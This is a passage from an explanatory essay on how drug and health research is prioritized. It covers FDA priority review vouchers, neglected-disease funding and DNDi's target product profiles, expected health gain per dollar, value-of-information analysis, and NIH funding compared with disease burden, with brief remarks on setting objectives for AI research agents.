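| Miltefosine | Leishmaniasis | 2014 | Yes | 56 |
| Pretomanid | Tuberculosis | 2019 | No | 23 |
| Dengvaxia (vaccine) | Dengue | 2019 | No | 0.7 |
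| Moxidectin | River blindness | 2018 | No | 0 |

Two of the three most widely used products were old drugs, whose use largely reflects decades of work before the voucher. The best example of a new drug is bedaquiline, with about 800,000 courses delivered by health programs in more than 150 countries. Even for bedaquiline, the rate in the table rose from about 31 to 150 because an international buying agency negotiated lower prices. Moxidectin had not shipped by 2023, partly because the WHO required extensive further trials, on which its developer had to spend voucher money.

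The sale of the voucher for miltefosine had no visible effect on the drug's supply. Goh and colleagues report continuing shortages and minimum orders of up to 200,000 capsules. The drug's registration also reportedly lapsed in parts of Africa and Latin America because the company was reluctant to register it in affected countries. A course costs about $48,000 in the United States and $1.33 in Pakistan. American approval of benznidazole helped only slightly more. The number of people in the United States who obtained the drug rose from fewer than five a month to 13 a month, while about 300,000 people there have the infection that causes Chagas disease.

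### The program for rare childhood diseases

The FDA has awarded many more vouchers for rare childhood diseases, 63 across 47 diseases, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA’s rare pediatric disease voucher program revived by 2026 government funding bill*. As with orphan drugs, high prices make it more likely that the reward goes to a drug a company would have developed anyway. But a 2019 study by Hwang and colleagues found that eligible drugs became more likely to move from first human trials to the next stage after the program began.

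The program lapsed on December 20, 2024. Drugs that already had the right designation could still earn vouchers until September 30, 2026, under transitional rules described in FDA Law Blog's *Can the Tropical PRV Have Its Moment Again* (2025). The supply of new vouchers was therefore likely to shrink, and prices rose. Jazz Pharmaceuticals sold a voucher for $200 million in 2025, which BioSpace's *Jazz sells priority review voucher for $200M* calls the most expensive sale in almost a decade.

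Congress revived the pediatric voucher program on February 3, 2026, and the FDA's *Rare Pediatric Disease Designation and Priority Review Voucher Programs* gives September 30, 2029, as the last date for awards. Buyers can use either pediatric or tropical disease vouchers, so each additional pediatric voucher slightly lowers the price of a tropical one, and with it the prize for work on malaria or leishmaniasis. Researchers could now check whether developers started more tropical disease projects after voucher prices doubled, as they should have if the size of the prize matters.

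Akin's *Congress Rallies to Extend Rare Pediatric Disease Priority Review Voucher Program* explains that the same law gives the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, five years to report on whether the pediatric vouchers lead to new treatments. The report is due by February 2031, 16 months after the program expires. Unless the office finishes early, Congress will have to decide whether to renew the program again without its findings.

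### The same prize for every disease on the list

The tropical program lists 27 diseases, from tuberculosis, which affects millions of people, to guinea worm disease, which affects fewer than 100 a year and can be prevented with basic public health measures. A new drug for either would earn the same voucher. Gosnell and colleagues estimate that the malaria burden relevant to artemether/lumefantrine is about 37 million DALYs a year. The figure for fexinidazole, a sleeping sickness drug, is about 37,000. Both drugs won vouchers, and the value of each voucher depended on the market for faster reviews, not on disease burden. By 2023, vouchers had been awarded for only ten of the 27 diseases.

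A research agent that got full credit for every approved treatment on such a list could do what Knight did and look for old drugs to get approved in one more country. Some of that work would help patients, but the agent would get as much credit for it as for a new cure. Its objective should instead account for whether a treatment is already in use anywhere in the world, and weight each disease by how much health the work could restore.

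Rewarding actual use is harder, because use takes years to measure and depends on prices and health systems that the agent doesn't control. Aerts and colleagues suggest requiring voucher winners to submit a plan for getting the product to patients. Goh and colleagues would prefer to repeal the tropical disease program, but if it continues, they suggest tying vouchers to affordable prices and registration in affected countries. An agent could at least draft a plan for getting the drug to patients before anyone pays for a trial, which would show whether anyone is likely to make, buy and deliver it.

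## Research funding for neglected diseases

A voucher rewards a company after it succeeds, but most research on neglected diseases depends on advance funding. Companies rarely provide it because the patients are mainly poor and the drugs bring in little revenue. Governments and foundations supply most of the money, largely through grants, so their priorities help determine which diseases researchers study.

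### Why companies neglect these diseases

A drug for a neglected disease can reach far more patients than a drug for a rare one and still earn less. A drug that sells to 10 million people a year for $1 a course brings in $10 million. A rare-disease drug that sells to 20,000 people a year for $100,000 each brings in $2 billion.

Sleeping sickness, a parasitic infection spread by tsetse flies, is almost always fatal without treatment. Anderson (2026), in *Funders Float 'Natural Selection' For Non-Profit Neglected Disease Drug Developers*, recounts that doctors in the late 1990s still relied on melarsoprol, an arsenic-based drug that killed about one patient in 20. The manufacturer of a safer drug, eflornithine, had stopped making it in 1995 because it earned no profit. In 2000 American regulators approved a cream with the same active ingredient for unwanted facial hair. In 2001, after a campaign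 by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) and negotiations with the WHO, the manufacturer agreed to supply the sleeping sickness drug again.

Dengue, a viral disease spread by mosquitoes, has attracted more company research as it has spread into high-income countries, where customers are richer. According to G-FINDER, an annual survey of research funders and developers, companies spent more on dengue research from 2021 to 2023 than in the twelve years from 2007 to 2018. *Smart Decisions* (2025), Impact Global Health's report on the survey's results for 2023, no longer counts dengue vaccines as a neglected area of research because they now have a commercial market.

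### The 10/90 gap

The "10/90 gap" is the claim that only 10% of the world's health research money goes to the problems that cause 90% of its disease burden. It grew out of a 1990 report by the Commission on Health Research for Development, an independent international panel. The Commission estimated that the world spent $30 billion on health research in 1986, and that only $1.6 billion (about 5%) addressed the particular problems of developing countries. Those countries had 93% of the years of life lost to preventable deaths. The Global Forum for Health Research, a foundation in Geneva, later popularized the 10/90 figure.

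The comparison exaggerates the imbalance, because the 5% included only research aimed specifically at developing countries, while the 93% included deaths there from any preventable cause, some of which rich countries study heavily. A Kenyan with high blood pressure can benefit from a drug developed for Americans. Heart disease, cancer and diabetes now cause a larger share of illness in poorer countries than they did in 1986, so the slogan describes health research as a whole even less accurately today.

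For diseases with few rich patients, though, the shortage is real. Røttingen and colleagues estimated in 2013 that neglected diseases received about 1% of health research spending, which was then around $240 billion a year. (A newer figure sounds similar but concerns where researchers work. Devex's *90% of rich countries' global health R&D goes to domestic institutions* reports that about 90% of the $71 billion that rich countries spent on global health research between 2007 and 2023 stayed with institutions at home.)

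Counts of new drugs show a similar shortage. Trouiller and colleagues reported in 2002 that 16 of the 1,393 drugs with new active ingredients that reached the market between 1975 and 1999 were for tropical diseases or tuberculosis. Pedrique and colleagues reported in 2013 that 37 of the 850 new products from 2000 to 2011, or 4%, were for neglected diseases. Of these, 25 were new uses or formulations of existing drugs, eight were vaccines or other biological products, and only four were drugs with new active ingredients. Those four, three of them for malaria, made up about 1% of all drugs with new active ingredients, roughly the same share as in the earlier study.

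The 1% figure understates what patients gained, because new formulations can also matter a great deal to them. A malaria tablet that dissolves in water, for example, may save more children than a new drug they can't swallow.

### Where the money goes

In 2023, funders spent $4.17 billion on basic research and product development for neglected diseases. Adjusted for inflation, that was nearly $650 million below the 2018 peak. More than half of the fall came in 2022, mostly because inflation reduced the value of the grants. PATH's *Health R&D financing in Africa* (2026) reports a further drop of nearly $97 million in 2024.

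Late-stage research has suffered most. Funding for clinical trials and follow-up studies fell from $1.6 billion in 2018 to $1.07 billion in 2023, just as many products were becoming ready for expensive trials.

HIV, tuberculosis and malaria together received two-thirds of the 2023 total. Another 16% went to work that applied to several diseases, such as general-purpose diagnostic technology. At the other extreme, leptospirosis, scabies, Buruli ulcer, mycetoma, yaws and trachoma received a combined $6.2 million.

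The table compares research funding with the burden of six diseases or disease groups. The funding figures are for 2023 and come from Impact Global Health. The DALYs are for 2019 and come from the Global Burden of Disease study by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, except for sleeping sickness, whose figure Gosnell and colleagues used in their 2023 review of vouchers.

| Disease | Research funding | DALYs a year | Funding per DALY |
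|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeping sickness | $25 million | 37,000 | About $680 |
| Dengue | $113 million | 2.4 million | $47 |
| HIV | $1,269 million | 48 million | $26 |
| Tuberculosis | $806 million | 47 million | $17 |
| Malaria | $690 million | 46 million | $15 |
| Diarrheal diseases | $144 million | 81 million | $1.80 |

These ratios are rough. With Gosnell and colleagues' lower estimate of the malaria burden, the ratio for malaria would be $19. G-FINDER excludes much commercial HIV research aimed at rich countries, so the true ratio for HIV is higher.

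The ratio of funding to burden doesn't show on its own whether a disease gets too little or too much research money. Diarrhea has a low ratio, but clean water and oral rehydration solution, a cheap mixture of water, sugar and salts, already prevent many deaths, and delivering them more widely might help more than inventing another product. Sleeping sickness has a high ratio partly because decades of screening and treatment reduced its burden, and the disease could return if that work stopped.

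### Two donors supply two-thirds of the money

The US government provided 47% of the 2023 total and the Gates Foundation 19%. Edwards (2017) had already reported, in *R&D for neglected diseases reliant on just two donors, G-FINDER report warns*, that two donors supplied about two-thirds of the funding over the previous decade. The field relies on G-FINDER to measure this dependence, and Our World in Data's *Funding for technology* (2026) notes that the Gates Foundation pays for G-FINDER.

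There would be much less research on neglected diseases without donors' money, but one donor's decision can change what a whole field works on. In 2023 the Gates Foundation increased its tuberculosis funding by $61 million, much of it for a late-stage trial of the vaccine M72/AS01E. Worldwide funding for tuberculosis vaccines rose by 62% that year to a record $154 million. M72/AS01E may deserve the money, since an earlier trial found 50% protection after three years, but tuberculosis vaccine research worldwide now depends heavily on the foundation's judgment of it.

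Donors also affect the kind of work that researchers do. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US agency for medical research, provides more than 95% of the funding for histoplasmosis, a fungal infection, and spends almost all of it on basic research. Drugs for the disease received only about $100,000 in 2023. In dengue, money moved from basic research to drug development as companies replaced the NIH as the largest funder.

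The smallest fields are the most exposed to funders leaving. Research on vaccines and diagnostic tests for trachoma, an eye infection that can cause blindness, received an average of $2.6 million a year in the decade before 2021. A European Commission project then ended, the NIH stopped its remaining grant, and funding fell to zero in 2023. There was no obvious scientific reason to stop, because a first human trial had suggested that one of the vaccine candidates was worth testing further.

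### The American cuts of 2025 and 2026

Reports on the recent American cuts often combine health aid, which mostly pays for care and prevention, with research funding. Think Global Health (2025) reports an estimate that US health aid fell by more than $9 billion, or 67%, in 2025. Research funding comes mainly from a different budget. In 2023 the NIH supplied 93% of the US government's spending on neglected disease research, and the aid agency USAID about 3%. The aid cuts could still harm research indirectly, for example by closing clinics that recruit patients for trials.

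The cuts directly interrupted some research. GHTC's *Innovation interrupted*, a database from an advocacy coalition for global health technology, lists projects that lost support from the NIH, USAID and another US agency in 2025. The database includes only selected cases, so it can't show how much research stopped overall. The Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi), a nonprofit drug developer, warned that abruptly halting trials could harm participants, though it expected most of its own trials to continue in the near term.

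According to GHTC, interim House and Senate bills largely rejected the cuts proposed for 2026 to global health programs at the NIH, the State Department and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But a budget doesn't guarantee that an agency will spend the money, and the G-FINDER data available in mid-2026 ended in 2024, so it is too early to say how much research funding has been cut.

Other donors are unlikely to make up the difference. Anderson reports that the Gates Foundation cut its grants to product development partnerships by nearly a quarter in 2024. These partnerships are nonprofits, such as DNDi, that coordinate the development of new treatments. Britain is reducing its aid budget, and Germany plans further cuts to global health funding. DNDi spent 23% less on research in 2025 than the year before, though the American cuts were only one of several pressures on its budget.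 At a conference in Berlin in October 2026, a senior German research official told the partnerships that good work would no longer guarantee them funding.

### How DNDi chooses what to develop

MSF and research institutions from Brazil, France, India, Kenya and Malaysia founded DNDi in 2003. DNDi's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) describes the founders' conviction that "medical innovation should serve everyone, everywhere". That principle doesn't say which project to fund first, so DNDi uses a more specific process:

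1. *Patient needs.* Staff ask doctors, researchers and health officials in affected countries where existing treatments fail.
2. *A target product profile.* This is a written specification of the treatment wanted. It covers matters such as who will take it, how, for how long, how safe and effective it must be, and what it may cost. It usually gives both an ideal and a minimum acceptable value for each.
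3. *Portfolio review.* Outside scientific advisers compare projects with their profiles and with one another, and DNDi's board decides on the overall portfolio.
4. *Partners.* DNDi relies on companies for compounds and manufacturing, and on hospitals and research institutes in affected countries for trials.

Fexinidazole, a treatment for the more common form of sleeping sickness, went through all four steps. In the mid-2000s, the safer treatment for late-stage disease was eflornithine, which required four intravenous infusions a day for two weeks. Many patients lived far from any hospital that could provide it. Doctors also had to take fluid from the spine to learn whether the parasite had reached the brain, because early and late disease needed different drugs. DNDi therefore looked for an oral drug that worked in both stages and was safe to use in basic clinics.

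DNDi and its partners searched more than 700 compounds from a promising chemical family. They found fexinidazole, which the German company Hoechst had begun developing around 1980 and then abandoned. Sanofi, which had absorbed Hoechst's drug business, joined the project in 2009 to handle manufacturing and registration.

By the time the main trial began in 2012, doctors had a better standard treatment, a combination of tablets and fewer infusions. The trial compared ten days of fexinidazole tablets with that combination in 394 patients with late-stage disease. After 18 months, treatment had succeeded in 91% of patients given fexinidazole and 98% of those given the combination. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a success rate up to 13 percentage points lower for fexinidazole because it was much easier to give. European regulators endorsed fexinidazole in November 2018, and the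 Democratic Republic of the Congo, which has most of the cases, approved it the next month. WHO guidelines still recommended infusions for the most severe cases, where the tablets worked less well.

If DNDi had ranked treatments by cure rate alone, fexinidazole tablets would have ranked below the infusions. But suppose that 90 out of 100 patients in a district can get the tablets and only 60 can reach a hospital for infusions. At the trial's success rates, the tablets would cure about 82 of the 100 and the infusions about 59. These access figures are invented, but they show why the profile has to describe how patients live as well as what the drug does in a trial.

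The profile also gave DNDi a reason to look for a better treatment, because ten days of tablets met its acceptable standard but not its ideal one. DNDi and Sanofi went on to develop acoziborole, which patients take as a single dose. The Democratic Republic of the Congo registered it in June 2026.

Snakebite is another case where practical circumstances should shape the specification. At least 75% of deaths occur before the victim reaches a hospital, so a better hospital antivenom can't prevent most of them. Varespladib, a drug that victims could swallow soon after a bite, did not clearly meet its main goal in a mid-stage trial, but patients who received it within five hours did benefit. That finding comes from part of the trial's data and needs confirmation, but those early hours are when people most need a new treatment.

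A profile also makes it easier to recognize a product that falls short. A new test for yaws, a disfiguring skin infection, failed to meet the WHO's profile when researchers tried it under real-world conditions. Without a written standard, its developers could more easily have presented good laboratory results as success.

The people drafting a profile can get it wrong. If they set the minimum too high, developers may abandon a useful treatment, and if they consult only specialists in capital cities, they may misjudge what rural clinics can manage. A profile also doesn't determine how to divide money between diseases. DNDi can specify an excellent treatment for mycetoma, a disfiguring infection usually of the foot, and still need funding for the trial.

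### Does each dollar return $405?

Advocates often cite an estimate that every dollar spent on neglected disease research returns $405. PATH repeats it, along with an estimate that the research could save 40.7 million lives between 2000 and 2040. TB Alliance's *Funding for TB and Neglected Disease Research Must Increase* (2025) traces the $405 figure to a May 2024 report by Impact Global Health.

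The $405 is an estimate of value to society, which includes a dollar value for better health and longer lives. Funders and health ministries don't receive this money. Patton (2025) explains in *The new reality of R&D funding for neglected tropical diseases* that the estimate covers existing products and those that researchers expect to arrive by 2040.

The benefit of a future product depends on several guesses multiplied together:

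expected value = chance of success × people reached × health gained per person × dollar value of that health

If a forecast assumes a 50% chance of success and 40 million people reached, but the true figures are 25% and 20 million, the expected value is a quarter of the forecast. It is easy to overestimate either figure. A company recently gave up on a late-stage HIV vaccine after two failed trials, and moxidectin, the river blindness drug from the previous section, had not shipped five years after its approval.

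In January 2024 Impact Global Health, then called Policy Cures Research, estimated the return at "over a hundred dollars" per dollar in *Neglected Disease Research and Development* (2024). Its estimate four months later was about four times higher. The January figure was preliminary, and either return would make the research an excellent investment, but a change of that size suggests that the result depends heavily on method. Impact Global Health also produces material for campaigns to increase research funding, which is another reason to want an independent estimate.

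Even if the figure of $405 per dollar is accurate, it is an average, and a funder needs to know what the next project would add. Suppose ten projects cost $100 million each, nine fail, and the tenth produces a malaria vaccine worth $405 billion. The average return is $405 per dollar. An eleventh project to develop a similar vaccine might add almost nothing, because the first vaccine already protects most of the same children. A project on a disease that fewer researchers work on might add more, or might fail like the other nine. The average supports spending more on the field as a whole, but a funder can't use it to choose between tuberculosis and trachoma.

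### Writing the specification before the search

A research agent could adopt the priorities of the NIH and the Gates Foundation without anyone intending it. If its objective measures tractability by the number of recent papers or trials, tuberculosis vaccines will look more promising after a large Gates grant, and trachoma vaccines will look less promising after the European project ends. The agent would then direct even more work to problems that are already well funded. To limit this, the agent's designers could have it record who funded the evidence behind each score, and check whether a problem looks intractable because attempts failed or because nobody funded any.

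Funders could also give the agent a target product profile instead of a disease name. An agent told to find a snakebite treatment might work on a stronger antivenom because there is plenty of laboratory data on antivenoms. If the profile specifies a drug that a farmer can swallow within an hour of a bite, without refrigeration or a nurse, the agent has to look for a different kind of treatment. People who treat snakebite and people who have survived it should help write the profile before the agent starts searching.

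## Choosing research by expected health gain per dollar

A target product profile helps a funder specify a treatment for one disease, but not choose which disease to work on. Some foundations and health economists choose by estimating how much health each project would add per dollar. This method makes a funder state guesses that would otherwise stay hidden, and a research agent could apply it to thousands of projects. But the result can depend heavily on numbers that nobody can measure well.

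### The formula, term by term

expected gain per dollar = (burden × share removable × chance of success × counterfactual share) ÷ cost

- *Burden* is the disease's yearly toll in DALYs.
- *Share removable* is how much of that burden a successful treatment would remove in practice. A drug that halves the harm but reaches only 40% of patients removes 20%.
- *Chance of success* covers every stage from the first idea to approval. A project with a 50% chance of passing each of three stages has a 12.5% chance overall.
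- *Counterfactual share* is the project's counterfactual impact as a fraction of the whole gain. If a treatment will be useful for 20 years and another team would have developed it one year later, the share is one twentieth, or 5%.
- *Cost* includes validation as well as discovery.

As with the estimate of $405 per dollar, an error in any term carries through to the result.

*Guide to Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations for Global Health and Wellbeing* (Hickman, 2025) describes a similar formula used by the funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The formula multiplies the benefit per year by the number of years and the chance of success, then divides by the cost. The funder measures a grant's counterfactual impact by how many years sooner the grant brings a benefit, and assumes five years by default. Staff use a shorter period in busy fields and a longer one in neglected ones.

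### How cheap discovery can reverse a ranking

Suppose a funder is choosing between projects on two invented diseases.

| | Disease A | Disease B |
|---|---|---|
| Burden per year | 10 million DALYs | 500,000 DALYs |
| Share removable | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of success | 10% | 10% |
| Counterfactual share | 5% | 80% |
| Expected gain per year | 10,000 DALYs | 8,000 DALYs |
| Cost of discovery | $16 million | $2 million |
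| Cost of validation | $4 million | $8 million |
| **Gain per $1 million** | **500 DALYs** | **800 DALYs** |
| **Gain per $1 million if discovery is free** | **2,500 DALYs** | **1,000 DALYs** |

Disease A has 20 times the burden of disease B, but so many other teams are working on A that a project on it is expected to produce only a quarter more health gain than a project on B. The project on A also costs twice as much, so the project on B has the higher expected health gain per dollar.

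If AI makes discovery free, the expected gains stay the same, but A's cost falls by 80%, from $20 million to $4 million, so its gain per dollar rises fivefold. B's cost falls by only 20%, from $10 million to $8 million, so its gain per dollar rises by a quarter. The two projects are equal, at 900 DALYs per $1 million, when discovery costs have fallen by about 56%, and A is ahead if they fall further.

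Other teams would have the same AI, though. If they made faster progress on A, its counterfactual share would fall. If that share fell from 5% to less than 2% while B's stayed at 80%, B would lead again even if discovery cost nothing. An agent therefore needs to update its estimates of what other researchers will do as well as its costs.

Forecasts of the savings have been modest. The Center for Policy Impact's *Health and economic benefits of improving efficiencies in product development* (2024) estimated that AI and smarter trials could cut the cost of developing products for neglected diseases by 16%, from $40.2 billion to $33.6 billion. That estimate predates today's research agents. Cutting every project's cost by the same percentage would not change the ranking, so a funder needs to know which projects spend most of their money on work that AI can do.

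### An estimate for a tuberculosis trial

Coefficient Giving's *How We Use Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations in Our Grantmaking* (2025) shows the method applied to a real grant. The grant would help pay for a mid-stage trial of atorvastatin, a cheap cholesterol drug, as an addition to standard tuberculosis treatment. The estimate went as follows:

1. By the end of the final trial, about 5.5 million people a year would be receiving treatment for tuberculosis that responds to standard drugs. If 60% of them also took atorvastatin, it would reach 3.3 million people.
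2. The drug might cut their risk of death from 6% to 5.4%, which would prevent about 19,900 deaths a year.
3. At 27 DALYs per death, that comes to about 539,500 DALYs a year.
4. The grant would bring this benefit forward by one year.
5. The remaining trials had a 40% chance of success, and the whole effort would cost about $7 million.

This is roughly 31,000 DALYs per $1 million. Coefficient Giving values each DALY at $100,000, so it estimated a return of about 3,000 times the cost. Its minimum for a grant is slightly over 2,000 times the cost.

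More than a year after making the grant, the funder listed the changes it would make to its estimate. It would lower the chance of success to 30%, which on its own would leave the grant just above the minimum. It would also allow 18 years for widespread adoption instead of eight, and assume the grant brought adoption forward by three years instead of one. If tuberculosis cases keep falling by 2% a year, as the original estimate assumed, these changes together raise the return by about 80%.

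The largest change was to the estimate of when doctors would have adopted atorvastatin without the grant. The funder will find this number the hardest to check because no one will ever observe it, whereas a trial will show whether the drug works.

### What a study is worth

Some studies help people choose between existing treatments rather than producing a new one. Such a study's *value of information* is the expected gain from choosing after the study rather than before it.

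Suppose a new treatment is equally likely to give each patient 4 more units of health than current care or 2 fewer.

| Decision | If the treatment is good | If the treatment is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep current care | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adopt the treatment now | 4 | −2 | 1 |
| Decide after a perfect study | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Without a study, doctors should adopt the treatment, because it gains 1 unit on average. A perfect study would let them avoid the treatment if it is harmful, which would raise the average gain to 2 units. A study is therefore worth at most 1 unit per patient.

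A real study is worth less because it can be wrong. If it gives the right answer 80% of the time, doctors should adopt the treatment after a good result and reject it after a bad one. The average gain is then 1.4 units per patient, so the study is worth 0.4. If it is right only 60% of the time, it is worth nothing, because the treatment would gain 0.4 units on average even after a bad result, and doctors should adopt it whatever the study finds.

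If patients receive current care until the study ends, each misses out on an average gain of 1 unit. In that case, even a perfect study improves health overall only if more patients need the treatment after the study than during it.

The same reasoning can help decide what a study should measure. *The cost-effectiveness of penicillin allergy assessment pathway (PAAP)* estimated the value of a possible follow-on trial of allergy testing. A trial with 1,267 more participants would be worth £17.2 million if it measured only clinical outcomes, but £241.5 million if it also measured costs and quality of life. A smaller trial of 840 people would be worth slightly more, £241.7 million, because recruiting the extra participants would cost more than their data were worth.

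A cheap, unglamorous study can be the most useful. *Practical metrics for establishing the health benefits of research* (2020) compared possible studies of HIV self-testing programs in Malawi. A study of the programs' costs that finished within a year would avert 67,000 disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). Research on health outcomes would avert 12,000, and only if it ran alongside the programs. An agent that looked for novel findings would probably rank the outcomes research first.

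### Value of information in choosing trials

SWOG, an American network that runs cancer trials, tested whether such estimates would affect which trials it supported. In *Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review*, Carlson, Kim and colleagues (2018) calculated the value of information for nine proposed trials. The estimates depended on how uncertain the treatment decision was, how much the trial would reduce that uncertainty, how much harm a wrong decision would do, and how many patients would face the decision. Members of SWOG's executive committee scored each proposal from 1 (best) to 5 before and after seeing its estimate.

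Seven of the nine proposals' scores got worse and one improved, but no proposal moved between approval and rejection. The trial with by far the highest estimated value, $16.4 billion, was for cancers of unknown origin. The committee initially gave it the worst score, 4.00, and didn't change it.

The evidence that the estimates changed anyone's priorities is weak. Carlson and colleagues found no significant link between a trial's estimated value and the change in its score, and they had no comparison group that rescored the proposals without seeing the estimates. Of the 12 members who answered a survey afterward, five supported adding the method to SWOG's reviews and two opposed it.

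Some researchers complained that the method penalized their trials for the high price of the drugs they were testing. Five of the nine trials had a negative value when the estimate included healthcare costs, but all nine had a positive value when it counted only health. Whether a trial looked worthwhile could therefore depend on whether its sponsor counted the drug's price.

The charity evaluator GiveWell has used value of information to plan a trial. GiveWell's *Development Innovation Lab at the University of Chicago* (2023) explains that adding chlorine to drinking water probably reduces deaths among children under five by about 12%, though this figure is highly uncertain. GiveWell could spend about $50 million a year on chlorination programs that were close to its funding threshold, so a better estimate might redirect a lot of money. GiveWell calculated that the information from a $10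 million trial would be worth 12 times as much as giving the same amount in cash to poor households.

GiveWell first spent $1.8 million on a smaller study and on planning, and estimated a 60% chance that it would fund the next phase by September 2023. According to GiveWell's *University of California, Berkeley* (2025), it was still paying in May 2025 for a $2.1 million study to help judge whether a trial large enough to detect an effect on deaths was feasible. A long delay lowers a study's value because GiveWell has to make funding decisions before the result arrives.

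### Does NIH funding follow disease burden?

The NIH does not allocate its budget by expected health gain per dollar. Researchers have compared its spending on each disease with the disease's burden in the United States.

| Study | Year of funding | Number of conditions | Variation in funding that DALYs explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues | 1996 | 29 | 39% |
| Gillum and colleagues | 2006 | 29 | 33% |
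| Ballreich and colleagues | 2019 | 46 | 29% |
| Carter and Gevorkian | 2019 | 26 (without HIV) | 5% |

A figure of 100% would mean that a disease's burden predicted its funding exactly. In the first study, published in 1999, Gross, Anderson and Powe found that AIDS, breast cancer, diabetes and dementia received generous funding whichever measure of burden they used. Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease often caused by smoking, received less than expected, as did peptic ulcers and conditions around birth.

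Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues repeated the comparison a decade later in *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease* (2011). AIDS received $2.5 billion more than its burden predicted. Depression received $719 million less, injuries $691 million less and COPD $613 million less. The amount charities raised for a disease also helped predict its NIH funding, which suggests that public sympathy or lobbying affects funding.

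Past funding predicts current funding much better than burden does. Ballreich, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category*, found that funding in 2008 explained 88% of the variation in funding across diseases in 2019. Changes in a disease's burden were barely correlated with changes in its funding (0.08). For example, the share of American DALYs due to drug use disorders rose by 58%, while NIH funding for them rose by 25% after inflation. The share due to Alzheimer's disease and other dementias rose by only 4%, while funding for them rose by 352%.

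*The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease* (Carter and Gevorkian, 2024) reports a much weaker relationship than Ballreich and colleagues found, although both studies cover 2019. It includes fewer diseases and compares each disease's share of funding directly with its share of burden, whereas the earlier studies used logarithms, which reduce the influence of extreme values. The 5% in the table therefore doesn't show that the relationship collapsed.

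Carter and Gevorkian attribute the decline in their figures after 2016 to Congress's decision to increase spending on Alzheimer's research. Some researchers responded by mentioning Alzheimer's in grant applications that had little to do with it. An agent whose objective named a favored disease could do the same.

The National Academies' *Aligning Investments in Therapeutic Development with Therapeutic Need* (2025) is the most recent broad comparison, covering 59 disease areas in 2021. Heart disease, COPD, headaches, and back and neck pain received little money relative to their burden, while HIV and dementia again received a lot. A narrower study from January 2026, *Identifying Over- and Underfunded Diseases by Comparing National Institutes of Health Funding*, found a correlation of 0.32 between burden and funding among skin diseases. Melanoma received almost four times its expected share,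 and itching more than four times.

### Why matching money to burden doesn't maximize health

These comparisons help find diseases that a funder may have overlooked. But if the NIH matched its spending to burden exactly, it would ignore every other term in the formula.

Suppose each doubling of research funding for a disease adds the same amount of health, and that this amount depends on the disease's burden and tractability:

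health gain = burden × tractability × log(funding)

The next dollar spent on a disease then adds health equal to burden × tractability ÷ funding. A funder gets the most health by moving money between diseases until the next dollar adds the same amount for every disease, which happens when each disease's funding is proportional to its burden × tractability.

Suppose the funder has $90 million for two diseases. The first has a burden of 3 million DALYs and a tractability of 1, and the second has a burden of 1 million DALYs and a tractability of 6. If the funder divides the money in proportion to burden, the first disease gets $67.5 million and the second gets $22.5 million. To maximize health, the funder would instead give $30 million to the first and $60 million to the second. Dividing money in proportion to burden maximizes health in this model only if all diseases are equally tractable.

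A disease's current burden in the United States is also a poor measure of what research could achieve. Research takes decades to reach patients, and dementia will probably affect more people by then. HIV has a far larger burden worldwide than in the United States. Low research funding may also mean that a good treatment already exists, as with diarrhea.

Coefficient Giving's *A Quantitative Approach to Vaccine Funding* (2025) uses the ratio of funding to disease burden only to shortlist vaccines for investigation. The funder used the burden forecast for 2050 instead of current burden, then assessed whether each vaccine was feasible. Funding for HIV was about $84 a year per forecast DALY, compared with less than $1 for hepatitis C, although these figures omit much of the research aimed at rich countries. The funder made grants for hepatitis C because a vaccine seemed achievable, and noted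 that HIV's rapid mutation makes a vaccine much harder to develop.

None of this justifies the NIH's actual spending. Ballreich and colleagues doubt that scientific opportunity explains its priorities, because the most promising diseases to study would probably have changed more over 11 years. They think a more likely reason is that researchers and institutions are invested in particular diseases and argue for continued funding. The NIH has since announced an end to pay-lines, which are fixed cutoffs in peer-review scores (NIH, 2026). Its institutes can now give more weight to disease burden, but also to anything else they consider important.

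### The chances of success are guesses

A funder who picks one project over another has judged which is more likely to succeed, even without writing down a probability. Critics of the formula object that nobody knows the chance that an untested idea will work, but if the funder writes down an estimate, someone can at least check it later.

Funders can also improve their guesses. Coefficient Giving starts from past success rates, such as a 50% chance that a drug in the first stage of human trials will reach the second, and adjusts them for each project. Hickman reports that a review of about 1,000 of its staff's predictions found them slightly optimistic. Events they had considered about 40% likely happened about 35% of the time. GiveWell's *Forecasting Research Institute* (2025) describes how GiveWell paid for outside forecasts of a chlorination trial's results.

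Past success rates don't help with a problem that nobody has come close to solving. *Make your own cost-effectiveness Fermi estimates for one-off problems* suggests asking how much total work, as a multiple of the work done so far, would give a 20% chance of success. Suppose the answer is ten times, and each doubling of the total adds the same chance. A tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings, so each doubling adds about 6 percentage points. This is still a guess, but it is easier to debate than whether a problem is "promising".

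The objection is stronger when an agent ranks thousands of ideas. Suppose 1,000 ideas are equally good, and the agent guesses three terms of the formula for each. If each guess is equally likely to be double or half the true value, about 125 ideas will look eight times as good as they are and take the top places in the ranking. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, and good average calibration doesn't prevent it. The agent should move uncertain estimates closer to the average for similar projects, and run cheap tests on the leading ideas before anyone pays for a trial.

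### Basic research has uses that nobody foresees

Much basic research would score badly on the formula, because nobody can say which disease it will help. Carter and Gevorkian give the example of HIV research, which led to similar drugs for hepatitis C and to discoveries about the immune system that helped with other diseases. A calculation in the 1980s that counted only HIV patients would have missed these benefits.

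A defender of the formula can reply that unexpected benefits come from many kinds of research, so they don't show that HIV deserved more money than depression. If every project has roughly the same chance of an unexpected benefit, counting those benefits wouldn't change the ranking much. But that chance surely varies. A study of how cells copy DNA probably has more possible uses than a trial comparing two doses of an approved drug, even though no one could list them in advance.

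The formula is therefore much better suited to choosing between trials than between projects in basic biology. A funder could set aside a fixed share of its budget for basic research and judge that work by how much it would explain. The funder would have to guess the size of that share, but would not have to invent a DALY figure for every study of cell biology.

### Disabled people and small groups

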